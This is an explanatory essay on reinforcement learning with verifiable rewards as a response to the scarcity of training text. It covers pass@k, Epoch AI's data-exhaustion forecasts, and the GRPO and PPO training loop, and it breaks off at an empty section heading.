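# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a way to extend language models when good training text is scarce

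## How language models are trained, and what a checkable reward is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. Developers apply RLVR late in training, mostly to mathematics, programming and work with software tools. The first and longest stage of training requires enormous amounts of well-written text, which is running short. RLVR has drawn interest in large part because developers supply problems and checkers, and the model itself writes the text it learns from.

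RLVR builds on two older ways of training, next-token prediction and imitation. A school arithmetic problem from *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating practice problems, can show how the three differ. A fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover each 9 miles of a city that is 72 miles across. How many minutes does it take to cover the whole city? The city is eight 9-mile stretches across, so the answer is 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes.

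### Text to predict

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, it does this across a very large body of text. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next tokens more probable. The error measure, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 at a probability of 25%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0 at 100%.

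Suppose a web page contains the fog problem and its solution. In pretraining, the model has to predict each token from the text before it, including "bank" after "fog", "miles" after "72" and, near the end, "2,048" after "8 × 256 =". Predicting 2,048 requires either multiplying or remembering the product, so a model can learn some arithmetic from predicting text. But the loss weights every token equally, so the product counts no more than "bank" does. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but the corrections are only as good as the text. If the page had 2,148 by mistake, training would push the model toward 2,148.

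Pretraining also takes a great deal of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 7B and 8 trillion for SmolLM3, both open models. SmolLM3 was then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens in midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on selected text such as code and worked solutions.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. Given the fog problem, it might well produce another word problem, because on exercise sheets one problem follows another.

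### A worked solution to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts. Each training example pairs a prompt with an example response. For the fog problem, the prompt is the question and the response is a short solution: 72 ÷ 9 = 8, then 8 × 256 = 2,048. Lambert explains that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response's tokens count. The model therefore learns to write solutions rather than to predict questions.

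Fine-tuning still provides a training signal for each token, and that signal favors one particular solution. A solver could also find the time per mile, about 28.4 minutes, and multiply by 72 to get the same answer, 2,048, but fine-tuning on the first solution gives the second no credit.

Somebody also has to write the solutions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) started from roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open model family from late 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts is a useful size for this stage, and that the benefit of adding more falls off quickly. The quality of the examples may also limit how good the model can become. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first widely used reasoning model, argues that a model trained to copy human reasoning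 can't surpass its examples.

### A question with an answer key

Reinforcement learning throws the worked solution away. All that is left of the fog problem is the question and the number 2,048.

The model is now called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from older reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns probabilities to actions in each state of the world. In the simplest setup for language models, the prompt is the state and the entire response is the action. One complete attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. Because the policy samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can produce different rollouts. Suppose there are three. The first divides 72 by 9, multiplies the result by 256 and answers 2,048. The second multiplies 256 by 9 and answers 2,304. The third uses the time per mile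 and answers 2,048.

A verifier is the program that scores rollouts. For school arithmetic, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used a very simple one that extracts the last number in the rollout and compares it with the answer key. The score is called the reward. *Tülu 3* gave 10 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Röpke and colleagues use 1 and 0, so the three rollouts above get rewards of 1, 0 and 1. Both correct routes get full credit, including the one that SFT ignored.

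This kind of verifier checks only the last number in a rollout, not the reasoning, so a rollout with two mistakes that cancel out gets a reward of 1. A rollout that ends on "34 hours and 8 minutes" gets 0 because its last number is 8, even though that is the correct length of time.

A task is the prompt together with its verifier, so the fog question becomes a different task if the checker requires the answer in hours. The environment is whatever tools and surroundings the model has while it works. In this example there is almost none, because the model only reads a question and writes an answer. If the model has a Python interpreter for the multiplication, the interpreter is the environment. In a programming task, the environment might be a whole code repository, and the rollout then includes every command the model issues. Usage in the literature varies because classical reinforcement learning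 counts the reward as part of the environment. Separating the environment and the reward is useful because one repository can serve for hundreds of tasks, each with its own tests.

Training aims for a policy with the highest average reward over the problems in the training set and the rollouts the policy produces for them (*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the formal version). When rewards are 1 or 0, the average reward on a problem is the probability p that a rollout gets it right. So RLVR tries to raise p on the training problems, in the hope that p also rises on other problems.

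This reward provides much less feedback than pretraining, which corrects the model at every token. A rollout of several thousand tokens gets a single score, which doesn't show which steps were good. However, the score evaluates the model's own attempts, including failures, and doesn't require an author who can write out a solution. The model does have to succeed occasionally, because if every rollout on a problem scores 0, the scores give no information about what would have worked.

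RLVR works mostly the same way as an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. A reward model could well score a fluent solution with the wrong answer, 2,304, higher than a curt one with the right answer, 2,048. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

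The open model OLMo 2 is an example of how little data the last step uses. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists the model's training sets by stage. OLMo 2's developers ran a round of preference tuning, which learns from comparisons between answers, before RLVR.

| Stage | Data | Signal | Amount in OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text of all kinds | The next token | 22.4 terabytes |
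| Midtraining | Selected text | The next token | 5.14 terabytes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | The next token of the answer | 939,000 examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers to one prompt | Which answer is better | 378,000 examples |
| RLVR | Prompts with a verifier | One score per rollout | 29,900 prompts |

The bottom row understates the scale of RLVR because it counts only questions. The model writes the answers, and training can use the same question many times. In one set of Tülu 3 experiments, Lambert and colleagues drew about 100,000 rollouts from 7,473 arithmetic problems, or about 13 passes through the set. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the successor to OLMo 2, describes the same stages in the same order, plus a stage for long documents after midtraining.

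### Counting successes over several attempts

Since rollouts vary, one attempt says little about whether a problem is within a model's reach. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.05 on each try, the chance that it fails all k = 16 tries is 0.95^16, or about 0.44. Its pass@16, the chance that it solves the problem at least once in those tries, is therefore about 0.56.

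Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure over from earlier work on program translation and applied it to OpenAI's programming model Codex. They print three sample problems on which a single Codex attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula turns those probabilities, and the 0.05 from above, into the following:

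| p (= pass@1) | pass@16 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Over their whole benchmark of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

The formula holds for one problem at a time. Two problems with p of 0.9 and 0.005 have an average p of about 0.45, and putting 0.45 into the formula gives a pass@16 of almost exactly 1. The true average is 0.54, because 16 samples usually include no correct answer to the hard problem. In practice p is unknown, and Chen and colleagues warn that plugging in the observed success rate gives a biased result. They drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain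 at least one correct answer. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still gives this estimator as the standard one.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where variety among the samples helps. Comparisons of pass@k between models therefore mean little unless the sampling was comparable.

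A high pass@k is more useful in training than to a user, because a verifier can identify the correct answers among the k, while a user with a real question has no answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 rollouts per question. With 16 rollouts, a problem with p = 0.05 yields at least one success to learn from 56% of the time, and a problem with p = 0.005 only 8% of the time.

### Where the method came from

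Researchers used this method before it had its current name. In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write solutions, fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. They noted that this loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said at the time that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked, so o1 is included in this history on the basis of OpenAI's brief description. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in Tülu 3 in November 2024, and described the method as a simplified form of earlier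 approaches, including STaR. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a public description of the method at large scale, and Lambert credits it with making RLVR popular.

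## The shortage of good text and the case for reinforcement learning

By the time DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR popular in January 2025, researchers had been warning for more than two years that pretraining would run short of good text. The warning is based on how a model's loss depends on its size and the amount of text it trains on.

### Why larger models need more text

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for this in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the same work. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, state it as

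L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text.

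*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinchilla study found a = 0.34. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, the second term therefore shrinks to 10^(−0.34), or 46%, of its former size, while the third doesn't change. However large the model gets, its loss can't fall below E + B/D^b.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations in total. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a fixed C, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 6D²/20, or D = √(20C/6). The ideal amount of text therefore grows with the square root of the amount of computation. With a hundred times the computation, the ideal is ten times the text and a model ten times as large.

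The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which implies that they need about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text each year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, the figure Kim and colleagues use.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI produced the most cited forecast of when demand for training text will catch up with supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion usable tokens of public human-written text, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

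In the full paper, Villalobos and colleagues start from Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives 510 trillion. Because much of that text is poor or duplicated, they judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates. But a model can train on the same text more than once, and they count repetition as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition is equivalent to tripling that amount, the result is about 300 trillion.

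They then projected the size of training sets, which had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010. They forecast with 80% confidence that a single training run will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. The median year is 2028, when the run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. The 6ND formula gives a rough check. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and 6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28. The published figure is higher mostly because it assumes the stock will have reached about 400 trillion tokens by the time one run uses all of it, for which the same formula gives 4.8 × 10^28.

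The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", meaning they train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends. Many do, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that overtraining by a factor of 5 moves the date to 2027, and that a factor of 100 moves it to 2025. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

In an earlier forecast, made in 2022, Epoch predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Epoch assumed that about half of all good text came from books, scientific papers and other curated collections, which put the stock at only about 10 trillion tokens. Two later findings raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models better than curated collections do, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Other researchers found that models can train on the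 same text several times with little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. These findings moved the expected exhaustion date for high-quality text from 2024 to 2028, and further findings could easily move it again.

The forecast also covers only the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to get around the shortage and keep making progress. They calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, enlarging the model could help as much as up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

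### Where the supply stands in 2026

Judging by published token counts, nobody has used up the stock yet. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 15.5 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K2.5, trained on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which is 11% of Epoch's 300 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their counts, so the largest training sets may be much larger.

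Growth from 15 trillion to 33 trillion in two years is about 1.5-fold a year, well below the 2.4-fold trend. From 33 trillion in mid-2026, a developer would reach 300 trillion around the start of 2029 at the faster rate and in late 2031 at the slower one. A projection based on computing power gives a date close to the earlier of these. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the level at which text runs out in the forecast. At fivefold annual growth, training runs would reach that level just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, in mid-2028.

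These calculations are rough, partly because the 20-token rule fits newer models badly. The rule is for models that use every parameter on every token, but DeepSeek-V4 activates only 49 billion of its parameters for each token. It trained on about 21 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, and about 670 counting only the active ones.

Good text is already scarce enough that AI companies pay for it. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google had signed deals for text from Reddit and news publishers. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese business article from July 2026, reports that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Snorkel AI, which used to sell labeling tools and now sells finished training sets, tripled its valuation within a year to more than $3.5 billion.

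The shortage also differs by language. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share holds for Epoch's 510 trillion tokens, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on. The Chinese government plans to build national training datasets by 2028.

Token counts leave out quality, which has mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public model designs from the same years. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, far fewer than a commercial run uses, so the ratio might be different at full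 scale. Still, developers have been getting more out of each token, and they could get more from a fixed stock of text than they do now.

### Stretching the text, and finding more of it

Kim and colleagues asked what a developer should do with limited text and unlimited computing power. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, repeating the text lowered the loss at first and then raised it, because the models started to memorize the text. Making the models larger didn't help much either, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

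Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew, toward a projected limit of 3.43. The second was to use an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models had a projected limit of 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings, so several small models can do better than one model of any size. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes combined. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they distilled eight models into a single model the size of one member and kept 83% of the benefit.

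The gain was larger on mathematical text. An ensemble that went over 4 billion tokens several times beat ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection, a reported 17.5-fold saving. The 5.17-fold saving is less certain because it compares projected limits for infinitely large models and comes from 200 million tokens, about 1/165,000 of DeepSeek-V4's training set. The fitted curves predict that the saving persists with more text, but nobody has published a test near commercial scale.

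Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added to strong weight decay by training the model on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized details. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla law fits badly when text repeats. The law adds separate terms for model size and text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In their experiments, a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones. Bryant and Liu propose a law that counts unique tokens separately from total tokens and includes an overfitting term that grows when a model is large relative to its text. The law can also account for prices.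 As text becomes more expensive, the best plan uses less of it and makes more passes over it.

Developers could also look for text outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps would bring the total stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering. But training on private messages would violate users' privacy and risk lawsuits, and competing companies hold the data. Images, video and audio could triple the available data, according to The Decoder's report on a different Epoch study, but Villalobos and colleagues thought there were too few existing images and videos to prevent a shortage.

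One way to compare these options is by how long each would postpone the shortage. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a method that multiplies the effective supply of text by g postpones the shortage by ln g / ln 2.4 years.

| Response | Gain | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating text | Up to 5× | Experiments, already counted in the 300 trillion | 1.8 years |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 5.17× | Kim and colleagues, projected from 200 million tokens | 1.9 years |
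| Hiding random tokens | 1.3× | Xu and colleagues, 200 to 400 million tokens | 0.3 years |
| Private text | Up to 3,000 trillion raw tokens | Villalobos and colleagues, estimate | 1.5 years (their figure) |
| Images, video and audio | 3× | The Decoder, estimate | 1.3 years |

Demand grows exponentially, so even a fivefold saving lasts less than two years at that rate. It would last about four years at the 1.5-fold annual growth of recent open models.

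Paying people to write more wouldn't solve the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models can produce text at a much lower cost than people can. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, more than most training sets contain. But when researchers repeatedly trained models on model output, the text became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. Villalobos and colleagues report much better results in mathematics, programming and games, where it is relatively easy to check what a model produces. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, recommends giving the model a reliable source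 to write from, such as an encyclopedia article, or checking its output and discarding the failures. The second method is already close to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The essay doesn't quantify the gain from either method.

### The argument for learning from checked attempts

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, called the broader idea the "era of experience". Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, describe it as a shift from heavy reliance on human supervision to models that improve through their own experience. Part of the appeal is that experience could take a model beyond what people already know. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Villalobos and colleagues likewise think that models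 will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it.

The argument for applying reinforcement learning to language models is that developers can use computing power to generate and check attempts at problems, in place of some of the text they lack. People seldom write down how experts reason, so more text wouldn't supply much of that reasoning. But a model can generate its own attempts, and checking an answer often takes less work than writing a good solution.

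The claim about expert reasoning holds better in some fields than in others. Scientific papers present results, and *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that they seldom include the experiment design, the failed attempts or the discussions among colleagues. In programming, by contrast, public repositories hold more than a billion commits (saved changes), along with discussions of what went wrong and why. This is awkward for the argument because programming, one of the main uses of RLVR, is also where people have recorded their work most thoroughly. Laboratory science has the thinnest record, but a program often can't check the answer unless someone runs an experiment. Mathematics suits the argument best, since published solutions usually leave out the false starts and a program can check many of the answers.

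Checking is easy for the fog problem, where the verifier only has to compare a number with 2,048. It is often easy in programming too, because writing a test for a bug is usually easier than fixing it. Easy checking helps less when the task itself takes a lot of work to build. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, note that developers have to construct most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, so problems for RLVR are also scarce. A legal opinion or a short story may have no answer key, although some researchers try to compute rewards from ordinary text.

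RLVR depends on the text its base model was trained on. A model can generate unlimited attempts at a problem, but it learns nothing if they all fail, and a model with no pretraining would almost never solve a word problem by chance. DeepSeek-V4's developers applied RLVR only after pretraining the model on 33 trillion tokens and fine-tuning it on selected examples. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which RLVR on a single problem did about as well as RLVR on 7,500, and another in which some models improved even when the rewards were spurious. These results suggest that some of the gain comes from reasoning the model had already learned from text.

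The argument's conclusion is that computing power can replace some text. The clearest evidence is Kourabi and Patel's report that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months came from later training. If they are right, the company improved its models substantially without a larger pretraining run. But computing power can replace only some of what text teaches. A model that has never read the length of a river can guess it, but a reward of 0 indicates only that the guess was wrong. For facts, a model usually needs text that contains them or a tool that looks them up.

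*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* also questions whether most developers need reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used it to train R1, then taught much smaller models to reason by fine-tuning them on R1's written solutions. On this view, reinforcement learning may be needed only to reach a new ability the first time, and distillation can then pass that ability to other models. Fewer developers would then need RLVR, but someone would still have to produce the first solutions.

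### Whether the shortage explains why laboratories adopted it

Running out of text was probably not why laboratories turned to RLVR. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, the largest published training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch's estimate of the stock of text.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers two other reasons why pretraining runs grew more slowly for a time. Companies didn't have enough chips. An Epoch researcher estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. By this account, RLVR was attractive because a given amount of computing power improved models more there than in another round of pretraining, however much text was available. Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI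 had pretraining problems during this period, which it has since fixed, while Anthropic, xAI and especially Google were still making significant gains from larger pretraining runs.

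## The training loop: sample answers, score them, update the model

The computing power that laboratories put into RLVR goes into a loop that repeats thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the loop for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. One step looks like this:

1. The training program draws 32 questions from the training set.
2. The policy writes 16 rollouts for each question, 512 in total.
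3. The verifier gives each rollout a reward.
4. The program computes an advantage for each rollout, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected.
5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters slightly, so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages become less probable.

The next step starts from the updated policy. To save time, DeepSeek generated the rollouts for 16 updates at once, 8,192 in all. By the last update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts, and several of the methods below deal with that mismatch.

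### What the training maximizes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

J = average of r(q, o) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here q is a question, o is a rollout and r is its reward. π is the policy, so π(o | q) is the probability that the policy answers q with o. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from an earlier point, usually the start of training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(o | q) / π_ref(o | q)) over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence is multiplied by the coefficient β to give a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. If the policy's typical rollout has become 148 times as probable as it was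 under the reference model, the divergence is about 5, because log 148 ≈ 5. With the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, the penalty is only 0.005.

The penalty comes from RLHF, where developers keep the policy close to where it started because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this problem, and that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also drops it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DeepSeek kept the penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy moved more than how far it moved.

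### The policy gradient

The training program can't calculate how a small change in the parameters would change the verifier's verdict, because the verifier is a separate program that outputs only a score. But it can calculate how the change would affect the probability of each rollout, and this turns out to be enough. Ignoring the penalty, the gradient of the objective is

∇J = average of r(q, o) · ∇ log π(o | q).

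The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The log probability of a rollout is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same weight, the reward of the entire rollout. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same ∇ log π, computed on an example answer. The policy gradient therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own rollouts, each weighted by its reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for any other, the model imitates its correct rollouts and ignores the rest.

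This works but is noisy. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward on that question, and r − b is called the advantage. If the policy solves a question 90% of the time, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure −0.9, so a rare failure affects the update much more than any one success. Subtracting b doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same b still gives zero.

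### PPO's clipped ratio

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, was the standard update rule for RLHF. It deals with rollouts that an earlier version of the policy wrote. For each token, PPO computes the ratio

w = π(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the policy that generated the rollout, and both probabilities take the preceding text into account. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the updates accumulate. With A as the token's advantage, PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

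min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function leaves w unchanged between the two limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, the term for a token in a good rollout stops growing once w reaches 1.2, so the token stops contributing to updates from that batch. A token in a bad rollout stops contributing once w falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that clipping never blocks a correction. For example, if a token in a good rollout has become less probable, PPO still increases its probability.

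PPO estimates the advantage with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished rollout. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. DeepSeek also found the prediction hard to learn for long reasoning, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the beginning.

### GRPO's advantage, with eight rollouts

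Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but does without the value model. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group's own scores serve as the baseline. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token in the rollout gets this advantage.

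Suppose the policy attempts the fog problem eight times and two rollouts end in 2,048. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The last column of the table shows the total upward push from the question, which is the number of correct rollouts times their advantage. The wrong rollouts always push down by the same total amount.

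| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight rollouts are correct, or none are, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the question, even though generating the rollouts took just as much computing power as for other questions.

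This is why problem difficulty matters so much. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. That is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, and 4% at p = 0.005. Larger groups help with hard questions but take more compute. Difficulty also depends on the model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem can be out of reach for one base model, useful for another and too easy for a third. Difficulty also changes during training, and a question stops being useful once the policy has learned to solve it every time. Developers therefore put a lot of work into choosing problems of the right difficulty.

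GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it doesn't need a second network or the extra tuning. DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when it used the default setting in most open-source versions, but came close after DeepSeek tuned that setting.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. It is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. In their first GRPO runs, ByteDance's researchers found that entropy fell quickly and the rollouts for some questions became nearly identical, a problem called entropy collapse. A group of nearly identical rollouts is usually all right or all wrong, so collapse leaves little signal to learn from. The policy also stops trying approaches that might have worked better, which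 can lower pass@k at large k.

Rewarding correct answers can by itself reduce entropy, as a simplified version of the fog problem shows. Suppose the policy has only three possible responses, which are dividing first (probability 0.6), using the time per mile (0.1), and making a mistake (0.3). The average reward is 0.7, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.3. If the policy stores one adjustable score (a logit) for each response, the policy gradient changes each logit by the response's probability times its advantage. The first route's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the second's by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Both routes are correct, but the policy samples the first more often and so reinforces it more. After one update of that size, the odds of the first over the second rise from 6:1 to about 7:1, and the gap keeps growing with further updates.

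Clipping makes this worse. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens in good rollouts, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the rare token can rise only to about 0.012 before it drops out of the update. The common token's limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. ByteDance's remedy, "clip-higher", raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening that would let the policy push some tokens' probabilities toward zero. The effect of the higher limit compounds over training. A token that reached the limit on every batch of rollouts would need 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the old limit, and 16 under the new one.

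DeepSeek set ε much higher, to 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The company reported that a low value drops too many tokens from the update and hurts performance, while a high value can make training unstable.

Researchers disagree about how much entropy is desirable. Yu and colleagues describe one group that wants to reduce it because they think a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and makes mistakes because its sampling is too random. Others hold that lowering entropy makes the policy settle too early on what it can already do. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, gives this second view practical support. It used clip-higher and reports that this helped preserve entropy. High entropy isn't always healthy, though, since in ByteDance's runs it also rose when very long rollouts filled up with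 gibberish and repetition.

### What the later variants repair

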